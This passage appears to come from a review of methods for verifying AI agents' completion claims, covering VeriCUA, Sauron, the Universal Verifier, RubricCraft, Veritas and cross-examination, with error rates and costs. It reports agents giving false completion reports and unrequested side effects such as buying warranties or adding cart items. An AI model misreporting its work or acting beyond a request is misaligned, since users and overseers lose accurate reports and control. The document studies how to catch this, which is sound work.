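Under these rules, a completion message cannot confirm a requirement by itself, because it is the claim that the verifier is testing. An agent that saved the note and an agent that failed to save it without detecting the failure can write the same sentence. The message can still show where to look for evidence. If the agent writes that it saved the note under a new name, the verifier can open that file first.

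If the user asked a question, the agent's answer is the work to be verified. Sun and colleagues treat the submitted text as attested evidence of what the agent answered, but the verifier still has to check whether the answer is right.

Files that the agent made raise a similar problem, because they can be attested evidence of what the agent left behind and still contain false information. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun and colleagues found that their verifier accepted a failed attempt to recover a damaged database because it had used the agent's own repaired database as the standard for the correct contents. Switching the verifier to a stronger model did not correct the mistake. In *StateAct*, Yang and colleagues guard against a related error by not letting their verifier rely on evidence found only in a side file that the agent created.

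### What VeriCUA caught, and what reading files added

Sun and colleagues tested the online version of VeriCUA on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). It rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. Both baselines, the model-written script and a judge that saw only the request and the final screenshot, rejected fewer in all three settings. In one phone task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips. Both baselines accepted the run, while VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

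The 80% may include some reports on which VeriCUA abstained, because the paper's main scores count abstentions as failure verdicts. Across all failed runs, including those where the agent had not claimed success, VeriCUA accepted 8% on AndroidWorld, 14% on OSWorld and 5% on ScienceBoard. The screenshot judge accepted 15%, 28% and 25%. VeriCUA's OSWorld figure probably overstates its error rate, because the benchmark's own script had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 runs counted as false acceptances.

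Sun and colleagues also compared VeriCUA with and without code on AndroidWorld. The published rates imply that it confirmed 19 of 33 successful runs with screen checks alone, and 29 when it could also read files and databases. The false rejection rate, counting abstentions as rejections, fell from 42% to 12%. Each version accepted 3 of 41 failed runs, so in this small test file access helped VeriCUA recognise finished work but not catch more false claims.

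In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted songs queued in a particular order, and the agent queued them correctly. Both baselines rejected the run, but VeriCUA checked the music player's database and found the songs in the right order.

### Sauron and the February spending report

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, October 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron, which starts with a finished rubric and decides whether the agent met each requirement. It differs from VeriCUA mainly in checking each of its own claims against the source before using it.

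In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent answers, "Done—report updated." Behind this short reply are 51 recorded events, including 19 tool calls, and the rubric has 30 requirements. Three of them need different evidence:

- The stored savings goal is $20,000. The final state can settle this.
- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data. Sauron has to compare the report with the trace, which contains the data that the agent retrieved.
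- The agent consulted the Chase bank account before it reported the total. Only the trace shows the order of events.

A small model first groups requirements that are likely to need the same evidence. It also writes a short summary of the run, which can guide the search but does not count as evidence. A separate session of the main model then investigates each group.

The investigator queries the trace instead of receiving all of it, and each query returns only a limited amount of text. A broad query might list the places where "Amazon" occurs, and a narrower one then fetches a single value. The investigator finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data, so the reported Amazon total is $685.48 too low. A verifier that checked only whether the report existed and had an Amazon total would have missed the error.

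Before the investigator can use these figures, it has to submit each claim with its type and exact location, such as the field for the savings goal or the number of an event in the trace. The software fetches the content from that location. If the claim is exact, such as "the goal is $20,000", a program compares the claimed value with the fetched one.

Some claims need interpretation, such as the claim that the report attributes the overspending to one-off Amazon purchases. Sauron checks these with a model that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning cannot influence the result. The model rejects a claim that goes beyond the passage. The software also rejects a claim if it cannot retrieve the source. In the example, it rejects the claim that the agent emailed the report for this reason.

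The investigator then proposes a verdict on each requirement, and a final step checks whether the verified claims support it. The requirement about the Amazon total is unmet because the two verified totals differ. Sauron stores each verdict with a receipt that lists the claims behind it and their locations, so a person can look them up. If the investigator runs out of budget, the remaining requirements count as unmet, with a note that evidence is missing.

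Both verifiers are cautious when a search finds nothing. Sauron accepts the claim that an agent never used a certain tool only after a program has searched every recorded call, and VeriCUA gives little weight to a file search that finds nothing. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a case where a verifier lacked this caution. The task required a particular version of a software package, but a faulty copy of the trace had lost the line with the version number. The verifier took the missing line as proof of failure and rejected a run that had passed the benchmark's tests. When it used a stronger model, the verifier found other evidence of the version in the trace and accepted the run.

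### What each part of Sauron contributes

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with human judgments of 2,586 requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for finding unmet requirements. Sauron reached 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The next best verifier, Gandalf, which inspects the final state but not the trace, reached 0.92. The judge Autorubric, which read only the request and the agent's final response, reached 0.65.

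The researchers then removed or replaced parts of Sauron, one at a time, and tested each version on a smaller set of 860 decisions.

| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 (from 0.96) | Cost relative to full Sauron |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 100% |
| Whole trace in the prompt, no bounded queries on it | +0.01 | 303% |
| No summary of the run | 0.00 | 115% |
| No claim verification | −0.03 | 60% |
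| No isolated model for interpretive claims | −0.03 | 66% |
| Isolated model checks exact claims too | 0.00 | 101% |
| Separate investigation of each requirement | −0.01 | 163% |

Removing the trace reduced performance the most, but the size of the drop depends on the test set. About 40% of the 860 decisions came from runs with planted faults and their fault-free counterparts, and many of the faults were visible only in the trace. The loss is probably smaller in ordinary work, since Gandalf reached 0.92 without the trace. Sanayei and colleagues did not test a version with the trace but no final state.

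Removing claim verification lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.03 and its cost by 40%. The benefit of verification came entirely from the interpretive claims. Mechanically comparing exact claims made no measurable difference, because the isolated model also handled those well and they were fairly rare in this set. Bounded queries saved a lot of money but did not make the verdicts more accurate.

Sauron also had an advantage because people had already written a rubric for what the agent should achieve. Many verifiers lack one, and Yang and colleagues show that a verifier without one can accept most imperfect work. Their verifier saw the user's request and the saved files but none of the agent's messages. Across 108 long desktop tasks, it accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that it checked and rejected only one of the 29 fully successful ones. It did correctly detect on one task that the calendar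 contained only 8 of 14 events, although a complete copy was in the Downloads folder.

Yang and colleagues attribute only 14 of the 68 false acceptances to defects such as a file in the wrong place, which this kind of check should have caught. In most of the others, the agent had saved a wrong value or misunderstood the task, and the verifier read the same sources, interpreted them the same way and reached the same wrong answer. Even so, adding the verifier raised the share of tasks the agent fully completed from 23.1% to 26.9%.

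### Money and time

A judge that makes a single call is usually cheaper than a verifier that gathers evidence, but the choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of method. The table shows what Sanayei and colleagues paid to check all 100 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna is much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | Model | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.64 | $1.70 |
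| Sauron | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.91 | $7.80 |
| Autorubric | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | $76 |
| Sauron | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.92 | $388 |

With the same model, Sauron cost four to five times as much as Autorubric. But Sauron with the cheap model was far more accurate than Autorubric with the expensive one, and cost about a tenth as much. Autorubric's low cost also depends on how little it reads. When Sanayei and colleagues gave it the full trace in a separate test with planted faults, it cost $0.26 per case, compared with $0.21 for Sauron, though it still took only 14 seconds, compared with 30.

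Bounded queries save less when the verifier has to read most of the trace. On TRAIL, a benchmark that asks for every error in a recorded run, Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $841 for 148 traces, compared with $405 for a single-call judge, but Sauron found and located more of the errors.

Sun and colleagues report a larger difference for recordings. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA used at least 345,000 tokens per run, while three simpler judges together used at most 35,000. VeriCUA was right on 87.2% of all runs, and the benchmark's own single-call judge, using the same model, was right on 87.0%. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA was right on 70.4% and the single-call judge on 57.0%. A single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, nearly matched VeriCUA on the hardest runs, at 69.7%, and was right on 89.7% overall. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026)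 likewise finds that the gains from judges that gather evidence are uneven.

With access to the phone itself, VeriCUA took 97 seconds and used 39,200 tokens per run, compared with 60 seconds and 16,200 tokens for the model-written script. It spent about half of its time writing checks and a third evaluating the results, while reading the phone's data was quick. Sun and colleagues report that the system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* is much slower, needing tens of minutes to check a run that the agent can produce in about three.

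A verifier can save time by stopping once it has enough evidence for a verdict. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who use the name VeriCUA for a different verifier, describe a task that required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The small model they trained for this work looked for a slide without notes and stopped when it found one. Across three benchmarks, it agreed with the reference labels on 74% of runs, compared with 69% for GPT-5.4, and used roughly half as many tokens for inspection.

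### When the evidence is out of reach

A recording may lack the frame needed to settle the claim. On recorded runs from WebArena, Sun and colleagues had to use the fallback verdict in 23% of cases. Converting a frame into text for the judge can also lose information. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests whether agents' answers rest on what they saw, warns that this can make a correct answer look unsupported. Giving its judge the raw screenshots worked even worse, especially on long runs.

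Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took runs that a verifier had judged correctly and hid part of the trace to see whether the verdicts would change. When they showed several steps as a single action, or showed only the result of work that the agent had handed to a subagent, about 31% of the correct verdicts became wrong or unusable. When they removed earlier history, 20% did. Judges that gave an immediate verdict tended to make mistakes, while those that first had to assess the evidence more often gave no verdict. Restoring the missing parts corrected 85.5% of the failed verdicts.

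Access to the machine solves this problem only if the verifier can read the relevant data. In the AndroidWorld tests, VeriCUA had full administrator access to an emulated phone, which a user's phone would not normally allow. On phones, Cui and colleagues let their verifier use only the screen, without a command line or code. On the web, a verifier also depends on the connection, and *AJ-Bench* lists unstable network access as a limit on its results.

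A verifier can also change the state the agent left by inspecting it. Wang and colleagues note that opening menus or windows does this, and that repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the original state. Unsaved edits and open dialog boxes are especially easy to lose. Saving a copy of the whole machine avoids this problem, but Cui and colleagues found such copies slow to restore and expensive to store, so they restricted the verifier to reading when they wanted several opinions on the same run.

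Some checks cannot run even when all the files are available. One task in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* asked for outlines of cells in microscope images. Testing them required a particular image model, which the verifier could not run in its isolated environment. It marked all five attempts as unverified, although some had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. So Sun and colleagues had to rank the attempts by the share of smaller claims the verifier had confirmed, which put a failed attempt first.

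## Turning a request into requirements, and how valid work gets rejected

A verifier can reject finished work because the requirements it checks differ slightly from what the user asked for. People phrase requests loosely, so a person or a model has to turn each request into exact conditions before anyone can check a run. Any of those conditions may exclude work that would have satisfied the user. Better evidence does not correct this mistake, because it happens before the verifier examines any evidence.

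### Tests that refuse good work

The relabelling of OSWorld-Verified by Cui and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how often this can happen. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted 361 desktop tasks. The researchers checked every run that the benchmark's scripts had passed and found none that should have failed. Two annotators then reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed. One found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35, with 34 on both lists. Cui and colleagues changed a label only when both annotators agreed. The scripts had passed the agent on 55.9% of tasks, which implies about 159 rejections, and roughly one in five of those was wrong.

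The paper gives an example of each of three causes. In one task, the agent had to change Chrome's language to Korean. It used shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the script marked the attempt as failed. In another, the agent had to identify the mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. The agent saved the file as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script's list of permitted names included only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In a third task, the user wanted a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C.

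A user could hardly object to the first two results. The third is less clear because the agent left an empty column in the middle of the table, which some users would call a mistake.

Programming benchmarks have the same problem. *Veritas* cites a 2024 review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests could reject a valid solution. This figure doesn't measure how many valid solutions the tests actually rejected. Hand-written tests can also be too lenient. On Terminal-Bench, *Veritas* found that the official tests more often accepted wrong work than rejected correct work.

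Tests written by a model tend to be too strict. In *Veritas*, a model uses the task and its starting files to write a checking program before any agent has attempted the task. On Terminal-Bench, these programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. For one task, two other systems wrote their guess at the exact answer into their tests, which then rejected the reference solution. In a customer-service task, a test written by Claude Code rejected a correct flight booking with one free bag. When the model could look up the airline's rules, it found that the baggage allowance depends on membership, and its new test accepted the booking.

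Giving the model more information does not always help, though. *Veritas* also gives it nine short rules for writing checks, such as not testing details the task leaves open. Without these rules, the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct runs on tau2-bench, and its agreement with the official verdicts fell from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.25.

### Ambiguous success

An ambiguous success is a run that succeeds under one reasonable reading of the request and fails under another. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks an agent to add a Total column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The agent adds the right formulas but also changes the style of a header on another sheet. The agent succeeded if "unchanged" refers only to the data, but failed if it also covers the sheets' appearance.

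An ambiguous request differs from missing evidence. If the verifier could not open the other sheets, it could not check whether the agent had changed them, and access to the file would solve the problem. In the header example, what the agent did is already clear, but no further file or screenshot will show what the user meant. The verifier needs more evidence if a complete record of the run would decide the verdict. Otherwise, someone has to choose a reading of the request.

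Verifiers reject unambiguous successes as well as ambiguous ones. No sensible reading of "change the language to Korean" excludes shell commands, so that script was wrong. The column in D, by contrast, is an ambiguous success.

Existing systems often treat unclear wording and missing evidence alike. Hasanbeig and colleagues put every requirement that a judge cannot decide from evidence into a single category, "non-checkable", and their main example is the restyled header. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, a run passes only if it meets every requirement. If no requirement fails but the judge finds one ambiguous, the run is "unresolved" and counts as not passing. An agent can therefore lose a point because a requirement was worded unclearly.

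### How the Universal Verifier writes its rubric

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft published the Universal Verifier, the trace-reading system for web tasks compared with WebVoyager's judge in earlier sections. A model first turns the request into a rubric that assigns points to each requirement. The researchers estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with human labels during development. They describe several faults in their early rubrics and how they corrected them.

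The first was that the model added requirements that were not in the request. One user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then find songs by any of the performers on Spotify. The early rubric also gave points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to Spotify, none of which the user had asked for. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. The corrected rubric covered only the event details, the performers, the Spotify search and the songs. The same run scored 5 out of 6, which is above the 80% that Rosset and colleagues count as a success. It lost a point only for an incomplete event description. To prevent added requirements, the researchers tell the model to include only what the task makes necessary, and forbid it from grading information that the user did not ask for.

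Early rubrics also counted some errors twice. If one requirement was to identify the right neighbourhood and the next was to search for hotels there, an agent that picked the wrong neighbourhood lost points on both, even if it searched competently. The Universal Verifier now judges each step by what the agent knew at that point. In one run, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The agent lost points for the choice but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier judges separately whether the task was completed, and this run should not count as completed because the user got the wrong answer.

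The verifier became too lenient when a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, because the model adapted the requirements to what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues therefore have the model write the rubric from the task alone. Andrade and colleagues observed the same tendency when their judge described what success would look like and gave its verdict in one step.

Finally, some requirements apply only under certain conditions. A user asked how much a window seat would cost on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on specific dates, and wanted to be told if there were no flights. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed and 4 for reporting the seat price. If there were none, an agent that correctly said so could earn at most 9 of the 13 points, or 69%, and would fail. The Universal Verifier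 marks the price requirement as conditional when it writes the rubric. After the run, it checks whether direct flights existed. If they didn't, it removes those 4 points from the total, and the agent scores 9 out of 9.

Sauron, the verifier by Sanayei and colleagues, made this mistake in one of its tests. One requirement said that the agent should recheck the February data after the user asked whether the total was complete. The user never asked, but Sauron found no recheck and marked the requirement unmet.

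### Whether to write the rubric blind

A model that writes a rubric without seeing any runs cannot adapt it to the agent's mistakes, but it also cannot foresee every valid solution. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that some faults in a rubric are visible only when several attempts at the same task are compared. If attempts that look correct all fail one requirement, the requirement is probably unfair. If two attempts differ in a way that matters and still get the same score, the rubric is incomplete. In the workbook example, one agent might write formulas for the totals and another might paste in fixed numbers. Both columns look right, but only the first will update when the sales figures change, and the original rubric had no requirement that covered this.

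The test of RubricCraft covered 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three models. Rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original workbook passed 42.6% of the wrong results and failed 2.6% of those that the benchmark's own checker accepted. The RubricCraft rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong results and failed none of the accepted ones. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of looking at attempts, because the model that wrote the RubricCraft rubrics also saw how the reference solution differed from the original workbook, and its first drafts did about as well as the finished versions.

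The evidence for comparing attempts comes from a smaller experiment in which the researchers revised rubrics after looking at all three models' work. Reviewer agents examined 19 of the revisions that a single attempt had not prompted, and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. In some of the bad revisions, the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made. So agreement between attempts can reveal an unfair requirement, but it can also make a common error look like a valid alternative. A designer who uses this method should probably have a person approve any change that loosens a requirement.

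### How well the agent worked, and whether the task is done

The Universal Verifier gives two results, because an agent can do everything right and still leave the user with nothing. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = Σ points earned / Σ points available,

where both sums include only the requirements that apply. The outcome is a yes or no answer to a single question: would a reasonable user consider the task done?

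To calculate the process score, the verifier has to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. An agent cannot control whether a product is sold out, a restaurant has closed, or a site requires a login that the user never provided. It is responsible for which product it selects, whether it uses the available filters, whether it gives up after one attempt, and any false statements in its report. The table shows how Rosset and colleagues treat some typical cases.

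| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login page blocked the agent, which reported this clearly | Full credit | Failure |
| The site was down, and the agent got the correct result from another source | Success | Success |
| The agent selected the wrong date | Points deducted | Failure, if the mistake affects the goal |
| The agent bought the right product and added a warranty nobody had requested | Points deducted | Failure |
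| The request lacked necessary details, and the agent asked for them | Success | Success |
| The request lacked necessary details, and the agent guessed | Points deducted if the guess causes errors | Failure if the result is not what the user wanted |

A verifier should judge a completion claim by the outcome. If a login page blocks the agent, the customer does not have the product, however well the agent searched for it. The process score is more useful in training, where it would be a mistake to penalize an agent because a website was down.

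Unrequested side effects need a separate check, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. After scoring the rubric, the Universal Verifier looks through the run for actions with lasting effects that the user did not ask for. In one run, the user wanted to compare the shipping costs of a coolant sensor on two websites, and the agent added the sensor to the shopping cart. Rosset and colleagues almost always count a run with such a side effect as an outcome failure, and they lower the process score according to how serious the side effect is. Few people would object to failing a run in which the agent bought an unwanted warranty, because that costs the user money. But a user who got the right shipping comparison might still consider the task done, even with an item left in the cart.

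It can also be unclear whether a change was part of the task. The exact checker in Hasanbeig and colleagues' study failed all 37 results that differed from the reference only in cells the agent had not been asked to change. In one of these tasks, the agent had to find and fix "hardcoded values that should be formulas" in a financial model. It replaced a typed 0.053 with a link to another cell containing the same value. The checker treated this as damage to a cell that should have stayed the same, but the work earned full marks on the RubricCraft rubric.

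### Three hard cases

Even the question about a reasonable user does not have an obvious answer in every case. Rosset and colleagues discuss three examples:

- A user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference will take place. The agent names the main venue but omits the second one, in Mexico City.
- A user asks the agent to book a table through Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable.
- The agent reports a price of $5.95 as $6.

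Their rule is to judge by the user's primary intent. They assume that most users would forgive the rounded price, and that someone who wants a table does not much care which site the agent uses, "unless otherwise stated". They do not judge the NeurIPS answer.

These are assumptions about users, and they do not fit everyone. A researcher in Mexico deciding whether to attend would care a great deal about the second venue, even if someone writing a short news item might not. Rounding is harmless unless the user asks for something that costs less than $6.

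The booking is the hardest of the three because the user named a site. They may have picked it out of habit, or because they have a voucher that works only there. Elsewhere in the paper, the list of agent errors includes silently switching to another source and not trying the site the user named. The two rules are compatible if the agent tried Resy first, found no table and told the user that it had booked elsewhere. If it went straight to OpenTable without saying so, the run passes under the primary-intent rule even though the agent makes both of the listed errors.

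### Literal readings of a good rubric

A judge that reads a careful rubric too literally can still reject valid work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron disagreed with the human judges on 65 of Sanayei and colleagues' 2,586 requirements. The researchers reviewed all 65 and found that Sauron had read the requirement more strictly than the human judges in 48 cases and more leniently in 6. The other 11 had various causes, such as a misunderstood requirement or an exhausted budget. In all but three cases, the disagreement was about how to read the requirement rather than what the evidence showed.

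The strict readings were of two types. In 34 cases, Sauron marked a requirement unmet because of its exact wording or a single subclause. For example, one report was supposed to give the next billing date for Amazon Prime as May 22, 2026, and Sauron rejected it because the report had "next billing May 22" without the year. In the other 14 cases, the requirement prohibited something, and Sauron counted too much as a violation. One rubric prohibited changes to subscriptions and added in brackets "any modification other than the requested MEMORY.md update". The agent had written to a different memory file, which Sauron marked as a violation, but the people thought the rule was about subscriptions.

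Such strict misreadings affected only 1.9% of the requirements, but tasks in this set have 26 requirements on average. Under an all-or-nothing rule like that of *ShellBench*, one misreading fails the run. If misreadings were independent and equally likely for every requirement, almost 40% of flawless runs would fail. The true share is probably lower, because vague requirements tend to occur in the same tasks. Even so, a judge that is very accurate on single requirements may reject many good runs.

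Other verifiers make similar mistakes. Sun and colleagues traced both false rejections in their *Agent-as-a-Verifier* test to an over-literal reading of one clause in the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an answer that explained how GitHub can filter out suggestions that match public code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked a requirement as violated because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary measure.

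Rosset and colleagues saw the same problem while developing the Universal Verifier. It rejected runs because, for instance, the agent had assumed without proof that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, or had not distinguished an apartment from a rental unit. The first author responded with a general rule to separate trivial faults from critical ones. Later, an AI agent that was tuning the verifier's prompts added a question about whether a reasonable user would say the output is useful, and a list of faults that are always trivial, such as an approximate walking time. These changes corrected more than ten false rejections, and the researchers found the question more effective than a general instruction to be reasonable about minor issues. But the finished verifier still rejected about a third of the successful runs in the main test set.

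### The case for strictness

Verifiers should not simply be more forgiving, because a loose rubric can reward an agent for activity that doesn't complete the task. An annotator for Rosset and colleagues wrote that they had at first given too much credit to runs that "looked mostly correct". In one run, the user wanted a list of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. The agent found the right page and extracted the names but never gave the user the list. In another, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the filters correctly but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator noticed these failures only after reading the verifier's reasoning.

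Sometimes the user also means a clause literally. A task from AgentRewardBench asked the agent to open the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop, and the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. The benchmark's annotators accepted this, but an expert working with Rosset and colleagues did not, because the task specified a desktop. In another case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, a rule required the agent to read every file before editing it, but the agent edited a file it had just created without reading it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the run on the grounds that the file's contents were already available to the agent, but the reference label for the run was a rule violation.

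A good reply to part of this argument is that a verifier can be strict about the central request while being tolerant about its wording. The Brooklyn and Porsche runs failed on the main thing the user had asked for, and a reasonable user would not consider either task done. A verifier can reject both without also insisting on the year in a billing date.

The reply works less well when a company, not the user, wrote the rule. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports three tau-bench conversations that the benchmark counted as successes but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rejected. In each, the judge agreed that the agent had done what the customer wanted, but found that it had broken a procedural rule in the company's policy. One agent repeatedly wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policy prohibited. Another asked a customer to confirm the details of a laptop exchange,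 but according to the judge, its question did not explicitly cover something the policy required.

These are false rejections if the verifier is meant to check only that the customer got what they asked for. If it is also meant to check that the agent followed company policy, the judge may have been right, in which case the runs are what Cao and colleagues call corrupt successes. The purpose of a rule matters too. Requiring confirmation protects the customer from an exchange they did not want, which is a reason to enforce the rule literally. It is less obvious that a customer loses anything when the agent sends a message and makes a tool call in the same turn. A judge that has only the policy text cannot easily distinguish the rules the company would want enforced literally from the rest.

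### Remedies

One remedy is to mark which requirements are mandatory. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, by Sun and colleagues, labels a requirement "must" if the task makes acceptance depend on it and "should" otherwise. Only a violated "must" can refute the agent's claim. If the agent violates a "should", the claim can still be partially verified, and between attempts with the same verdict, the system prefers the one with fewer "should" violations. For the Amazon Prime report, the billing date could be a "must" and the year a "should", so the verifier would record the missing year without rejecting the claim. This helps only if the model applies the labels sensibly. The system still produced the two over-literal rejections, even though it also has a critic that looks for overly strict requirements.

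*Veritas* gives rules for writing each check. A check should test the result, not the method, and should be as loose as possible while still separating correct work from wrong work. For example, a test of an error message should usually check the type of error, not the exact text. If the verifier will have no evidence about a requirement, the model has to declare it unchecked instead of inventing a substitute. This last rule is meant for missing evidence and would be a poor way to handle ambiguity. In the workbook example, the verifier can see the restyled header, and leaving the requirement unchecked would also let a deleted sheet go undetected.

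When success depends on how a request is interpreted, the verdict can include the interpretation used, for example, "Accepted, taking 'unchanged' to mean the data. The agent also restyled a header on the second sheet." A user who cares about the header can then object without repeating the whole check. A rejection should be equally specific. In the Universal Verifier, if a run earns at least 95% of the rubric points, the model that decides the outcome must identify a specific critical problem before it can fail the run. Rosset and colleagues describe this rule as the most effective single change the AI agent made to their verifier. Some of the improvement was luck, however, since agreement with the human labels was lower when they ran the same version again.

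The most direct solution is for the agent to ask the user before it starts. In the workbook example, it could ask whether it may change the formatting of the other sheets, and both the agent and the verifier would then have to follow the answer. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, an agent isn't penalized for asking for information that the request lacks. But questions take up the user's time, and an agent that asked about every ambiguity would be tiresome to use. It makes sense to ask when the possible readings lead to different actions and a wrong choice would be hard to undo. Booking through a different site is a good example, because the user may have to pay a cancellation fee, whereas a rounded price is quick to correct.

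Hasanbeig and colleagues' comparison of attempts suggests a way to find some ambiguities that nobody foresaw. If two agents attempt the same task in a test environment and one puts the new column in C and the other in D, the difference shows what to ask the user before an agent changes the real file.

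## Cross-examination: splitting a claim into parts and testing each

Even with clear requirements and good access to the evidence, a verifier has to decide what to test. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a function that should sort invoices by date but puts some in the wrong order. The agent edits the function and reports, "Fixed. All tests pass." A verifier that cross-examines this claim splits it into parts, works out what would have to be true, and looks for a counterexample, rather than reading the edit and forming an overall impression. A working function must put December 2025 before January 2026, and it must not drop any invoices. The verifier can therefore run the function on a list that spans the new year, and one wrong result is enough to refute the claim.

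A correct result on one list is much weaker evidence than a wrong one, because the function could still fail on other lists. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a faulty function would have been to fail the same test.

### Questioning the agent and questioning the record

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an early study, adapted courtroom cross-examination to language models. An examiner model questioned the model that had made a factual claim, asked follow-up questions for up to five turns, and then ruled the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. Under questioning, it answered that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the wife of Zeus, so the examiner rejected the claim. The method caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of its rejections were right. Asking ChatGPT whether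 it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of false claims.

Cross-examination works when a false claim conflicts with another of the model's answers. It misses a mistake that the model repeats consistently, because the examiner can only compare the model's answers with each other. An agent's run also leaves a trace and a final state, so a verifier can check the agent's claims against those. If the agent claims that all tests pass, the verifier can run the tests.

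### How Agent-as-a-Verifier takes a claim apart

In Agent-as-a-Verifier, Sun and colleagues examine the record and the delivered files. Six model roles run in separate sessions. An ordinary program passes information between them and computes every verdict, so no model can approve a claim by itself.

Cross-examination starts with a claim graph, which maps what the agent claims and what each claim depends on. The program adds an entry for every recorded tool call, with a fingerprint of the result. A model called the extractor then adds the agent's assertions. In the invoice example, the agent might assert that the old function compared dates as text, that the new one compares them as dates, and that all tests pass. The graph ends in the final claim that the function now sorts invoices by date. The extractor finishes before any check runs, so the results cannot influence what the system tests.

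Next, a compiler writes the conditions under which each claim would be true. It may consult the trace and the files for the agent's assertions, but for the final claim it is given only the user's request and some basic information about the workspace before the run.

The compiler works from the request and does not see the agent's report, so the agent cannot narrow its goal to "the provided tests pass". Suppose the project's tests contain only invoices from a single year. They can all pass even if the function fails at the new year. A verifier that took its goal from the agent's report would then accept the claim, even though the request was for the right order whatever the dates.

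Separating the parts of a claim can also help the agent. If its statement that all tests pass is false, the final claim loses some support, but the system does not reject the final claim for that reason alone.

A critic then looks for cases where every condition holds but the claim is false, which would make the conditions too weak. For example, "The sample invoices come out in order" is too weak because a function that always returns the same list would satisfy it. The critic also looks for cases where the claim is true but a condition fails, which would make that condition too strict. "The function uses the datetime library" is too strict because a correct function might not use it. The compiler repairs the conditions in response, and the exchange can last four rounds. If an objection still stands at the end, the claim remains unverified.

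Three more roles handle each condition. The oracle proposes a check, such as a test, a calculation or a file search. The executor runs it and saves the evidence. The judger reviews whether the check settles the condition and whether it ran as proposed. It can order up to three repeats. A refutation counts only if the check decides the condition exactly as written. Reading the code, for example, can support a condition but cannot refute it.

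Finally, the program applies a fixed rule. If any mandatory condition is refuted, the final claim is refuted. The claim is fully verified only if every condition holds on decisive evidence, at least some of it from the delivered state. In all other cases, the claim gets one of three intermediate grades. A crashed check never counts in the agent's favour.

The rule limits the damage a single mistaken model can do, but models still interpret the request, choose the checks and review the evidence. In the experiments, the software also only partly enforced the limits on each role's tools and otherwise relied on instructions in the prompts.

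### The selection test and its six misses

In the selection test from the first section, the system picked a passing attempt on 30 of the 36 tasks with mixed results, while a score-based judge using the same model picked one on 24. On the other 53 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, all five recorded attempts had the same result, so the choice made no difference. Over all 89 tasks, the system picked a passing attempt on 80 and the judge on 74, and a perfect selector would have reached 86.

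The judge, LLM-as-a-Verifier, compares attempts in pairs and scores each one between 0 and 1. Of its 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 of the 36 tasks the best attempt led the next by less than 0.02. Such small differences can still rank the attempts correctly, but a little noise can reverse the order. The judge did better with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, when it calculated scores from the probabilities the model gave each possible answer. That version picked a passing attempt on about 28 of the 36 tasks. The remaining gap to Agent-as-a-Verifier is only about two tasks and could easily be luck.

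The six misses had three causes, each responsible for two.

| Cause | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier used the agent's own output as the standard | It accepted a failed attempt | The repaired database described earlier |
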